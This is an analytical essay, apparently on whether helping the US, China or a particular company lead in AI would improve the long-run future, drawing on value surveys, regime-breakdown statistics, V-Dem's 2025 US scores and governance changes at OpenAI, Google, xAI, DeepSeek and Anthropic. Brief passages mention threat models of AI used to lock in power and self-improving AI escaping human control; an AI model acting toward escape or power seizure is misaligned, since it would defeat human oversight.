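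Something like this may have happened with the single questions. Even after the filters, 18–20 per cent of American and British respondents agreed that we should create hell, compared with 51–57 per cent in the other four countries. In Pakistan 51 per cent agreed, but only 25 per cent also chose "Forever", and 10.5 per cent passed all three tests. The gap between Pakistan and the US was more than 30 points on the single question and disappeared when all three tests were applied.

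The three-part definition screens out most random answers. Somebody clicking at random has a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing and a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever", so only about 4 per cent of random clickers would meet it. Random clicking therefore can't produce a rate of 16–19 per cent, and would make the measured rate lower than the true one. The share who met the definition also held up when the authors dropped all the attention checks, so the high exclusion rate is a weaker reason to doubt the result than it first appears.

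The comparison between countries is less reliable. The researchers recruited their American and British respondents through one website, Prolific, and the Chinese, Turkish, Pakistani and Saudi ones through another, Positly, so apparent differences between countries may be differences between the websites' users. In the US, 39 per cent of the Prolific respondents were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 per cent of a separate Positly sample, which is closer to the true national figure. A more typical group of Americans might have wanted hell more often.

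The samples were also small. If the 1,084 respondents were split equally among the six countries, each country had about 180, and a six-point gap between two countries would have a margin of error of about seven points. Some respondents may also have liked the idea of hell as a deterrent, or read the question as asking whether evil people are bad.

Abstract answers like these are usually weak evidence of what people would do, since building a torture chamber takes a lot of work and leaves time to reconsider. The authors reply that with powerful enough AI, acting on a preference might take no more effort than answering a survey.

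They also found that people who wanted hell tended to agree that some people, texts or traditions are always right and should never be doubted. The correlation was moderate, at 0.32, but it connects two of the values that matter most, because people who hold both would be more inclined to do something terrible and less likely to realise it was a mistake.

### Tolerance, and how quickly it changes

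The World Values Survey has data on tolerance going back to 1981. Two political scientists who worked on it, Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, developed a theory of how values change as countries get richer. Inglehart argued that people who grow up poor and insecure value obedience to the group, while prosperity leads people to care more about expressing themselves. Welzel called the values that come with prosperity "emancipative", and thought that people who hold them go on to demand democracy. On this theory, China's values should come to resemble America's if China becomes rich enough, and advanced AI could make it very rich.

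So far, values in different countries have mostly grown further apart. Forty questions about values appear in every round of the survey, and 76 countries have taken part at least twice, with about 406,000 respondents between 1981 and 2022. Countries diverged on 27 of the 40 questions, and most of all on the emancipative values. The spread between national averages grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality can be justified, and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. People in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became more tolerant, while the averages for Asia and Africa hardly changed.

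The share of Australians who thought obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39 per cent when Australia first took part to 18 per cent in the latest survey. In Pakistan, the share rose from 32 per cent in the first survey to 49 per cent in the latest.

Poverty could explain why Pakistan didn't follow Australia, but it can't explain why acceptance of homosexuality rose less in Hong Kong than in Canada. Income per person was about $25,000 in both places in 2000 and had doubled by 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that homosexuality is always justifiable, Canada's average rose from 0.49 to 0.74 and Hong Kong's from 0.29 to 0.44.

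The gap between Canada and Hong Kong grew by half, so wealth alone did not make the two populations agree. But on this question, the big difference between the two cultures is about the same size as the change among Canadians over 20 years. Canadians' tolerance rose by 0.25, more than the 0.20 that separated them from Hong Kong in 2000, and by 2020 people in Hong Kong were nearly as tolerant as Canadians had been in 2000.

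Other values converged. In 2000 only 19 per cent of people in Hong Kong listed responsibility as an important quality for children, against 53 per cent of Canadians. By about 2020 the figures were 52 and 47 per cent. Differences between countries have also grown more slowly, with no clear increase between the 2000s and the 2010s. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 rules for ordinary behaviour and found that the rules have generally become looser. Even if all countries become more permissive, the differences between them can grow if some change faster than others.

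How much this matters for *d* depends on when lock-in happens, if it does. If it happens within a few years, values will have little time to change, so today's gaps are the relevant ones. If it is 30 or 40 years away, today's surveys are a poor guide to what either population will want by then, and the countries' systems of government may also have changed.

Surveys also can't show which end of the scale is better, because that is a moral judgement. A conservative Pakistani could look at the same figures and conclude that Australians have spent 40 years in moral decline. Most Western readers will disagree, and most people who want the US to lead probably will too. Whether the two sides would agree after enough reflection is a separate question.

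### From the public to the people in charge

All of these surveys describe the general public, and in China the public doesn't choose its rulers. Chinese respondents also may not feel free to answer honestly.

Researchers can test whether fear affects survey answers with a *list experiment*. They give half the respondents a list of, say, three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I support the Communist Party". If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, then about 60 per cent must agree with the sensitive one, although no individual has revealed their opinion of it.

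Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick ran list experiments in China and published them in The China Quarterly in 2024. Over 90 per cent of people expressed support for the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did in the list experiments.

Fear of answering honestly is a much smaller problem in China for most questions about values, such as whether children should be thrifty, but it is serious for questions about obedience, democracy and the state. It would make Chinese people look more content with authoritarian rule than they are, and so exaggerate the difference between the two publics. Some opponents of the death penalty might also hesitate to criticise a government policy to an interviewer.

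*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which compares AI models with people in China and the United States, had to leave out many parts of the World Values Survey. The survey has no Chinese data for some of its questions about security and political regimes, which are among the most relevant to how China would use a lead in AI. The Gallup survey left out Xinjiang and Tibet, which have less than 2 per cent of China's population but whose inhabitants have some of the strongest reasons to disagree with the government.

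Translation causes smaller errors. When Gallup tried out its questions in 22 countries, the word "lottery" troubled some Muslims, and "charity" confused people in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Falk and colleagues replaced both words and checked each translation by having it translated back into the original language. In Iran, someone still multiplied all the sums of money by ten by mistake. The survey about hell relies on words like "evil" and "deserve", which are surely harder to translate than "lottery".

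Even if everyone answered honestly and every translation were perfect, a country's leaders could still differ a lot from its national average. China's most powerful body, the Politburo Standing Committee, has seven members. If seven people were chosen at random from a population as varied as the ones Gallup surveyed, their average readiness to punish would typically differ from the national average by more than a third of a standard deviation, about four times the gap between the English-speaking countries and South and East Asia.

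Leaders aren't a random sample of the public. Liu's finding that Chinese elites favour the death penalty more than the public does is one sign of this. Research for the Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington, found that ordinary Chinese people with an authoritarian disposition, who value tradition, political obedience and deference to the majority, were keener than others for China to use its military strength, and less keen on international cooperation than nationalists were. A party that promotes people for obedience might end up with more people of this kind at the top, although it might also promote cautious people.

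The next generation of the elite may hold different views. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, reports that students at top universities strongly supported regulating AI and leaned towards thinking that developing it safely requires the US and China to cooperate. They ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of the listed causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. It will be decades before many of them hold high office, and the important decisions about AI may be made sooner.

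American voters choose their president and Congress, so the public's values count for more in the US. But they choose between a few candidates who wanted power enough to run, and they have no vote on who runs an AI company. If a small group in either country gained lasting control, that group's values would matter far more than the values Gallup could measure in the rest of the population.

The values of the AI itself might matter too, if its users rely on it for advice or let it make decisions. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* found that Chinese models still give answers closer to American values than to Chinese ones, which could affect the moral advice a Chinese official gets from them. The Chinese government may eventually change this through training, given its rule about socialist values.

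## How often powerful states change their system of government

American elections and courts, and Chinese party rule, affect the long-run future only if they survive until somebody turns a lead in AI into lasting control. In the formula, *s* is the probability that the favoured actor keeps its character until then. Values in a population usually take decades to change, but a system of government can collapse in a week. Political scientists have recorded the dates of such collapses in most of the world since the French Revolution.

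### Hazard rates

The *hazard rate* of a system of government is the chance that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. With a constant hazard rate h, the system survives one year with probability 1 − h, and T years in a row with probability (1 − h)^T. The chance that it ends at some point in those T years is

1 − (1 − h)^T.

Even a 1 per cent yearly chance that a system of government ends becomes a 26 per cent chance over 30 years. A 5 per cent yearly chance becomes 79 per cent.

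Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, found that 1 to 5 per cent of the world's regimes ended each year between 1880 and the First World War, a relatively stable period. About 20 per cent ended in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, and the rate was nearly as high in the years just after each world war.

Young regimes are more fragile than old ones, so using the average hazard rate for all regimes in the formula overstates the danger to one that has lasted a century. Uncertainty about the rate also matters, especially over long periods. Suppose a regime's hazard rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent a year. At the average of 3 per cent, it would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of lasting 300 years. But its overall chance is about 1 in 40, because there is a 50 per cent chance that its rate is 1 per cent, and regimes with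 that rate last 300 years about 5 per cent of the time. People who are unsure of the rate should therefore expect more very long-lived regimes than they would if they used the average rate.

### What counts as the end of a regime

Djuve and colleagues' dataset covers more than 1,900 regimes in 197 states, colonies and other territories between 1789 and 2016. They define a regime as the essential rules, written or unwritten, for choosing political leaders and keeping them in power. A regime continues when a president loses an election and leaves office. It may end when one general overthrows another, if different people now decide who rules. It also ends when the vote is extended from men to all adults, so by this definition a regime ended in the United States in 1920, when women won the vote.

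Djuve and colleagues set a fairly low bar for what counts as a regime change. For the years that both cover, an older dataset has 487 regimes and democratic periods, while theirs has 925. The older one treats Iran under the last two shahs as a single regime from 1925 to 1979, and theirs splits it at the Allied invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. Someone who worries only about drastic changes should probably cut the hazard rates by about half.

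Regimes most often ended through coups or through changes directed by their own rulers, such as turning a monarchy into a republic. Popular uprisings ended far fewer. Regimes were more likely to break down in poor countries, after slow growth, and when they mixed democratic and autocratic features. The usual explanation for the breakdown of mixed regimes is that they can't frighten their opponents as thoroughly as a dictatorship can, and also don't give them a fair chance of winning power legally.

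Djuve and colleagues measured democracy with an index from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project in which thousands of experts score countries from 0 to 1. In their main equation, the risk of breakdown peaks at a score of about 0.3. If income, growth and the other factors are equal, the odds of breakdown at 0.3 are about 18 times the odds at 0.9, but only about 1.4 times the odds at 0.1. So full democracies seem to be much more durable than closed dictatorships. These ratios are rough because the equation fits the risk to a simple curve, but they give some support to the view that American democracy will last and China's system will eventually change.

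### The great powers since 1900

Averages over 197 territories include many small, poor countries. Bolivia has had 45 regimes. The table lists China and the eight states that historians usually count as great powers in 1900. The dates for Russia and China come from Djuve and colleagues.

| State | Main changes of regime since 1900 |
|---|---|
| United States | None by force; votes for women in 1920 |
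| United Kingdom | None by force; equal votes for women in 1928 |
| France | German conquest in 1940; liberation in 1944; Fifth Republic in 1958–59 |
| Germany | Republic in 1918; Nazi rule in 1933; defeat in 1945; two states in 1949; reunification in 1990 |
| Italy | Fascist rule from 1922; fall of Mussolini in 1943; republic in 1946 |
| Japan | Defeat and occupation in 1945; new constitution in 1947 |
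| Austria-Hungary | Broke up in 1918 |
| Russia | New constitution in 1906; two revolutions in 1917; Soviet Union in 1922; its collapse in 1991; further changes in 1993 and 2012 |
| China | 13 changes from 1900 to 1949, including the end of the empire and the Communist victory; none since |

Six of the eight great powers of 1900 had lost their system of government to war, revolution or a violent takeover by 1945. Counting from 1900 until each state's first such break, or until the present for the US and the UK, the eight states had about 410 years of government in total. Six breaks in that time is a rate of about 1.5 per cent a year, which gives a state about a 36 per cent chance of a break over 30 years.

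All six breaks came during a world war or in the turmoil after one. There has been no world war since 1945, so the rate may be lower now. But the Soviet Union collapsed in peacetime, while it had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and few experts expected it.

Counting regimes also misses some of the changes that matter most. The dataset treats the People's Republic of China as one regime since 1949, a period that includes the famine after the Great Leap Forward, the Cultural Revolution, and the turn to markets and foreign trade after 1978. Someone who correctly predicted in 1975 that the same party would rule China in 2000 could still have been badly wrong about what it would do. Djuve and colleagues don't count China's removal of presidential term limits in 2018 as a change of regime, because the country was already a consolidated autocracy. But they do count the founding of the Soviet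 Union in 1922, although the same party stayed in charge.

So even without a regime change, an actor can lose the features that made people favour it, and some regime changes do not affect those features.

### A forecast for the United States

The case for an American lead depends mostly on the US remaining a democracy. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, used the record of past democracies to estimate how likely the US is to stop being one. His models predict a democracy's risk of failing from its income and growth, how long it has been democratic, how often democracy has failed there before, its current democracy score, and a few facts about its neighbours and the wider world. He then applied the models to US data.

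On V-Dem's measure, the estimated chance that a country like the US would stop being a democracy was 0.0007 a year, which compounds to about 2 per cent over 30 years. On Polity, a rival measure, it was 0.0004 a year. The estimated chance of losing the "free" rating given by the American organisation Freedom House was 0.006 a year, or about 17 per cent over 30 years. Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, and the gap between 2 and 17 per cent supports that warning.

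The estimates are low because the US is rich and has been a democracy for a long time. Based on the Polity data, Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to stop being a democracy than the US was in 2018, and Chile in 1972 was 234 times more likely. No democracy had ever failed when its estimated risk was as low as America's. The lowest risk at which one failed was in Greece in 1949, at about five times the American figure. Treisman calculated that the US economy would have to shrink by about 62 per cent in a year to raise the American risk to Chile's.

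These models did fairly well when Treisman tested them on events they hadn't seen. Using V-Dem data up to 2018, they placed four of the seven electoral democracies that failed in 2019–20 among the 20 at greatest risk, and did the same for all four liberal democracies that lost that status. That is slightly better than a machine-learning model with about 450 variables. But a list of 20 makes it easier to include the countries that fail, and a model can rank countries well while badly misestimating the risk for the safest ones.

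Leaving out foreign occupations, no democracy in Treisman's data had failed with an income above about $26,000 per person or after more than 52 years. That is reassuring for the US, but few democracies have ever been so rich or so old, so there is hardly any evidence about how often they fail. Even 1,000 years without a failure, added up across such countries, would be compatible with a 0.3 per cent chance of failure per year, about four times his V-Dem figure.

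### What the US lost in 2025

V-Dem defines an *electoral democracy* as a country with free and fair elections, more than one real party, and enough freedom of speech and association to make the elections meaningful. A *liberal democracy* also has courts and a legislature that restrain the executive, and equal protection of civil liberties. Treisman's figure of 0.0007 is the chance of falling below the electoral standard. He modelled the risk of falling below the liberal standard separately and found it very low in recent years.

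In 2025 the US fell below the second standard for the first time in over 50 years, according to V-Dem's annual survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). Its score for liberal democracy dropped from 0.75 to 0.57 in one year, the largest such drop in American history, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. A fall of this size took about four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán. The score for Congress's ability to restrain the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest in more than a century. The courts' score fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

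Nord and colleagues found elections largely unaffected, and V-Dem still classes the US as an electoral democracy. But V-Dem's experts score most aspects of elections only in election years, so the 2025 figures repeat the 2024 scores and are weak evidence about American elections in 2025.

Comparison with earlier failures suggests that wealth and age may not protect the US. In Treisman's data, which end in 2020, the richest country to lose liberal-democratic status was Poland in 2016, with an income of about $25,000 per person. The oldest liberal democracy to lose it was Portugal in 2020, after 44 years. In 2018, the US had an income of $55,000 per person and had been a liberal democracy for 50 years by V-Dem's count. If V-Dem is right that the US lost this status in 2025, it was about twice as rich as Poland had been and had been a liberal democracy for over a decade longer than Portugal.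 Israel, another rich country, lost the same status in 2023.

A surprise like this should lower one's confidence in a model that gave it a low probability. Suppose someone in 2021 was 90 per cent sure of a model in which the US had a 0.1 per cent chance of losing liberal-democratic status each year, and 10 per cent sure of one in which the yearly chance was 5 per cent. A loss within five years is about 45 times as likely under the second model. After seeing it happen, this person should be only about 17 per cent sure of the first. These percentages are invented, but any forecaster who had some doubt about the low figure should now have a lot more.

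This doesn't mean that the US is about to stop holding real elections. Its score for electoral democracy fell from 0.84 to 0.74. By Djuve and colleagues' equation, a fall of that size roughly doubles the odds of a breakdown. Doubling Treisman's annual probability of 0.0007 still gives only about 4 per cent over 30 years.

Which standard matters more depends on why someone favours the US. If the reason is that voters can remove a bad government, elections matter most. But much of the case against a Chinese lead rests on courts, a legislature and a press that can stop a leader from using AI to take permanent control. These are the liberal parts of democracy, and V-Dem's experts think they got much weaker in a single year.

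### Can V-Dem's experts be trusted?

Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators have doubts about how their colleagues present the data. In a commentary in the same volume, they call the lines between categories arbitrary, because V-Dem draws them across a continuous scale and two countries on opposite sides of a line may be almost identical. They also find some conclusions overstated, including those about how far democracy has declined worldwide. One of the four, Carl Henrik Knutsen, helped build the regime dataset.

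This criticism hardly affects the American result, because the US liberal-democracy score fell sharply whichever category the country is put in. The four critics defend the quality of the data and describe the fall as the largest in the country's history. They also point out that the score did not change by a statistically significant amount in 175 of 179 countries between 2024 and 2025, so the US stands out even on a cautious reading.

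Treisman more fundamentally doubts the experts' own judgement. He considered using V-Dem's scores for political polarisation but decided against it. Experts who know that a country later fell into civil war will find it hard not to see it as already divided, and their scores barely agree with opinion surveys where these exist. By these scores, the US in 2020 was more polarised than Rwanda in 1994, the year of the genocide, or Germany in 1932.

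That was one measure out of hundreds, but the same weakness could affect others. Many of the experts who score a country live there and follow its politics closely. Those alarmed by a president may give lower marks than they would for similar conduct in a country they know from books. Polity's staff made a stranger judgement when they coded the US as no longer a democracy in 2020, which Treisman thinks broke their own rules.

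Some of the evidence that power moved from Congress to the president doesn't depend on anyone's scores. The president signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor. The administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved, and dismissed independent inspectors general at about 17 agencies. A sceptic can reasonably doubt that 0.57 is the right score, or that the US is now as undemocratic as in 1965, when many Black Americans in the South still couldn't vote, but has less reason to doubt this shift in power.

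### The midterm elections

Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* argued in March 2026 that the midterm elections would test what remained of American democracy. The author feared that a bill requiring voters to prove citizenship and a Supreme Court case on who is a citizen would keep millions of eligible people from voting. Republicans held slim majorities in both houses, and losing either would greatly hinder the president.

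In November 2026 the Republicans lost both houses of Congress by wide margins. The Democrats take control in January 2027, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). This is good evidence that American elections can still punish the party in power, and the case for democracies leading in AI depends on that kind of correction. The result is also relevant to the part of the V-Dem score that fell furthest, because a Congress run by the president's opponents has strong reasons to investigate and to defend its control over spending.

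However, the midterms did not change who was president, and a president can veto bills and keep governing by executive order. Congress is also a weaker safeguard if it restrains only presidents of the other party.

Other countries' experience gives some reason for hope. Nord and colleagues report that about 70 per cent of the declines in democracy during the current worldwide wave were later reversed, often around the end of the first electoral cycle. Poland's democracy score has risen a lot since the party that presided over the decline lost power in 2023, but in 2025 it was still below its 2015 level.

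If democracies often recover, then *s* is higher than the hazard rate suggests. What counts is the actor's condition when lock-in happens, if it ever does, and earlier lapses may no longer matter by then. Suppose a democracy has a 1 per cent chance of lapsing each year and, after a lapse, a 10 per cent chance of recovering each year. Over a century it will probably lapse at least once (a 63 per cent chance), but the chance that it is in a lapse on any given date far in the future is only about 9 per cent. The weakness of this calculation is that it assumes lock-in is no more likely during a lapse than at other times. A government that its courts can no longer restrain has more reason to make its power permanent, and AI might help it prevent a recovery.

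### Which states to compare

The largest source of disagreement about *s* is the choice of *reference class*, the group of past cases used to estimate the hazard rate. Every choice in the table is defensible.

| Comparison | Chance of an end in the next year | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| All regimes, 1880 to the First World War | 1–5% | 26–79% |
| The eight great powers of 1900 | 1.5% | 36% |
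| China's own record since 1949 | 1.3% | 28% |
| The US's own record since 1788 | 0.4% | 11% |
| Democracies like the US (Treisman, V-Dem measure) | 0.07% | 2% |

The two rows about a country's own record use a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If a regime has lasted n years, and every yearly chance of its ending, from 0 to 1, seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that it lasts another m years is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the People's Republic, which is 77 years old, the chance of another 30 years is 78/108, or 72 per cent. For the US constitution, it is 239/269, or 89 per cent. Starting the American count after the Civil War lowers that to 84 per cent.

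One could also compare China only with other long-lived one-party states. By Djuve and colleagues' dates, the Soviet Union lasted 69 years and the long rule of Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party lasted 71. The People's Republic has outlived both, which might mean that it is close to ending, or that it has solved a problem that the others could not. The Soviet state fell apart, while Mexico's rulers opened up the electoral system and then lost a presidential election. With so few cases and such different endings, it is hard to predict when China will change, and even harder to predict what it would become.

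The record is mixed for states going through a technological upheaval, which might seem the closest match to states facing advanced AI. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes broke down often from 1798 to 1881 and from 1913 to 1995, with quieter periods in between and since. Factories and railways spread through Europe during the first unstable period, while electricity and the telephone spread largely during the quiet period that followed. Nobody has lived through the arrival of advanced AI, which could make governments less stable than any of these technologies did, or much more stable.

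The choice of comparison class matters less for the sign than the range from 2 to 79 per cent suggests, because *s* is only a multiplier in the condition for a positive sign, r/q < a·s·(d/v). If the great powers of 1900 are the right comparison and lock-in is 30 years away, *s* is about 0.64, which reduces the benefit of shifting the lead by roughly a third. That would change the sign only if the two sides of the condition were already fairly close. The highest rate in the table would cut the benefit by nearly four-fifths, but it comes from counting every kind of regime and every kind of change.

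If lock-in is only five years away, the chance of a break before then is just 7 per cent, even at the great-power rate. Over so short a period, the current condition of American institutions matters much more, as does whether the new Congress wins back some of the power the last one gave up.

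## What changes at AI companies say about trusting them

A company can change its owners, purpose and promises far more easily than a country can replace its constitution. Private companies still build most of the leading AI systems, and some engineers, investors and donors try to help one of them get ahead because they trust its founders or its safety policy. For these people, *s* in the formula is the probability that whatever made them trust the company will still be there when its lead starts to matter.

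| Date | Developer | Event |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | DeepMind | Google buys the company |
| December 2015 | OpenAI | Its founders set it up as a charity |
| March 2019 | OpenAI | It creates a profit-making arm |
| July 2023 | DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng founds it with money from a hedge fund |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | It publishes a policy of pausing if safeguards fall behind |
| November 2023 | OpenAI | The board fires the chief executive, who returns within a week |
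| By May 2024 | xAI | It gives up its status as a benefit corporation |
| February 2025 | Google | It drops its pledge not to build AI for weapons |
| March 2025 | xAI | It merges with the social network X |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | It completes a second restructuring |
| February 2026 | xAI | SpaceX buys it |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | It drops its commitment to pause |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | It lists its shares, then announces a delay to training |

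These five developers have existed for a combined total of about 40 years. In that time, their ownership or legal control has changed substantially at least six times, counting DeepMind's sale, OpenAI's two restructurings, xAI's two mergers and Anthropic's listing. That is about 15 per cent a year, ten times the rate at which the great powers of 1900 lost their systems of government. At that rate, a company has a 56 per cent chance of at least one such change within five years. The comparison with governments is loose, since a stock market listing is much milder than a revolution. But anyone who favours a company because of its legal structure should expect that structure to change fairly soon.

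### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI's founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, made it a charity so that pursuing profit would not distort its decisions. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, and in 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm under the charity's control. *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* reports that investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the charity would receive the rest. The cap would have mattered only if AI became extremely valuable, which is also the case that matters most for the long-run future. If a $1 billion investment had grown to $1 trillion, the investor would have kept $100 billion and the charity would have received the other $900 billion.

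In November 2023, the charity's board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many had been about to sell shares at a high price. Altman was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him left the board.

An outside law firm later concluded that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because they were worried about the safety of OpenAI's products. So the episode is poor evidence that OpenAI was reckless. It is good evidence that a charity board's legal powers can be of little use, because the directors had every right to fire Altman but couldn't make the staff stay.

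State officials did better. OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the charity's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI changed the plan after objections from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. The business became a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The charity still oversees the business but owns only 26 per cent, and the cap on returns is gone. Microsoft could also have blocked the plan, but agreed to it in return for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*.

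In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but much better than the original proposal. The attorneys general had obtained 20 concessions, the most important of which requires directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders in decisions about safety and security.

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and sued it in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed the charity's purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt the restructuring, which went through while the case was pending. A former donor usually has a much weaker right to enforce a charity's purpose than an attorney general does.

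OpenAI also changed how it describes its mission to the tax authorities. As Ebrahim noticed in *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, OpenAI used to say that it wanted to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its *Form 990* (2025), the mission is just to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Fortune (2026) reported that every earlier filing had contained the word "safely", but OpenAI seems to have first added it in the filing for 2022. The new sentence is also close to one in OpenAI's 2018 charter. So the missing word is weak evidence of a new attitude to safety. The missing phrase about financial return is more informative, because OpenAI had changed what it owes investors.

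### Terms of sale and pledges about weapons

DeepMind's founders tried to protect their purpose through the terms of the company's sale to Google. Google reportedly paid about £400 million, and agreed to set up an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. It never published the names of the board's members. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. The founders had most of their leverage before the sale, because afterwards they could only ask for changes or leave.

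Google made a more public promise in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. It published principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed both exclusions in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and a colleague explained the change in a post arguing that democracies should lead in AI. The pledge lasted nearly seven years with nothing to enforce it except the likely reaction of Google's staff.

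### Two companies that promised less

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. Usually only shareholders, who profit from the neglect, can sue such a company for neglecting its public purpose. By May 2024 xAI had given up the status without announcing it, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own purpose. xAI also promised to finish its safety framework by May 2025 but did not publish it until August. Musk has controlled the company through both of its mergers, so people who trusted or distrusted xAI because of him have had little reason to change their minds.

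DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, has changed the least. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls it, though the Chinese government could overrule him. He told an interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek would go on publishing its models for anyone to download, and that December it signed some general safety commitments with 16 other Chinese companies. DeepSeek never had a charity or a trust to dismantle. It has made few promises that it could break, and people outside China hear much less about its internal disputes than about OpenAI's, so its cleaner record is almost no evidence that it is more trustworthy.

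### Anthropic's trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. The founders gave Anthropic a *Long-Term Benefit Trust* with much of the power that OpenAI's charity had held over OpenAI. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose most of its directors.

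Shareholders have always been able to override Anthropic's trust. Under the original design, a large enough majority could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The required majority grew over time.

The balance of control at Anthropic changed when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, so public shareholders can't outvote them. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the special share disappears once fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. The trust chooses four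 of the seven directors, and dissolving it would take the consent of all seven founders and a majority of the shareholders' votes, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

These rules protect the trust from outside investors much better than from the founders. A pension fund that wants faster releases can't remove a trustee. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could together neutralise the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for more tests. Something very similar happened at OpenAI in 2023, though the staff there probably had less money at stake. NPR estimated the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each.

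The four current trustees of Anthropic's trust are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust has not been through a public fight like the one at OpenAI, so nobody can tell whether it would win one.

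### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which based the safeguards each model needed on what the model could do. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have specific defences ready. The original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

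Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. The new policy lists a few things Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its existing defences against chemical and biological misuse. A more demanding list has become a set of recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, expect Anthropic to adopt stronger measures from this list only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

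Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and no company could by itself achieve the strongest protection against theft by foreign states. In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers might take the lead.

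Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted most of it. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment that the company won't follow. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could mean a pause. In place of the lost commitment, Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, although it mostly evaluates itself.

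The weakness in Anthropic's explanation is that the company could have foreseen most of this in 2023, when it was already obvious that rivals might not pause and Congress might not act. A company that thinks it makes the world safer by staying ahead has a reason to withdraw any promise that threatens its lead.

The promise had also been weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended the exception to cases where any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still believed the commitment was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. Readers still disagree about what the company originally meant. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling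 Policy v3* quoted a general description of such if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to delay its AI "if needed". The commenter thought it would be odd to read an unstated exception for competitors into that promise.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, staff and the public. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The signatories, who agree on very little else, include safety researchers, Nobel laureates and people who want AI built as fast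 as possible.

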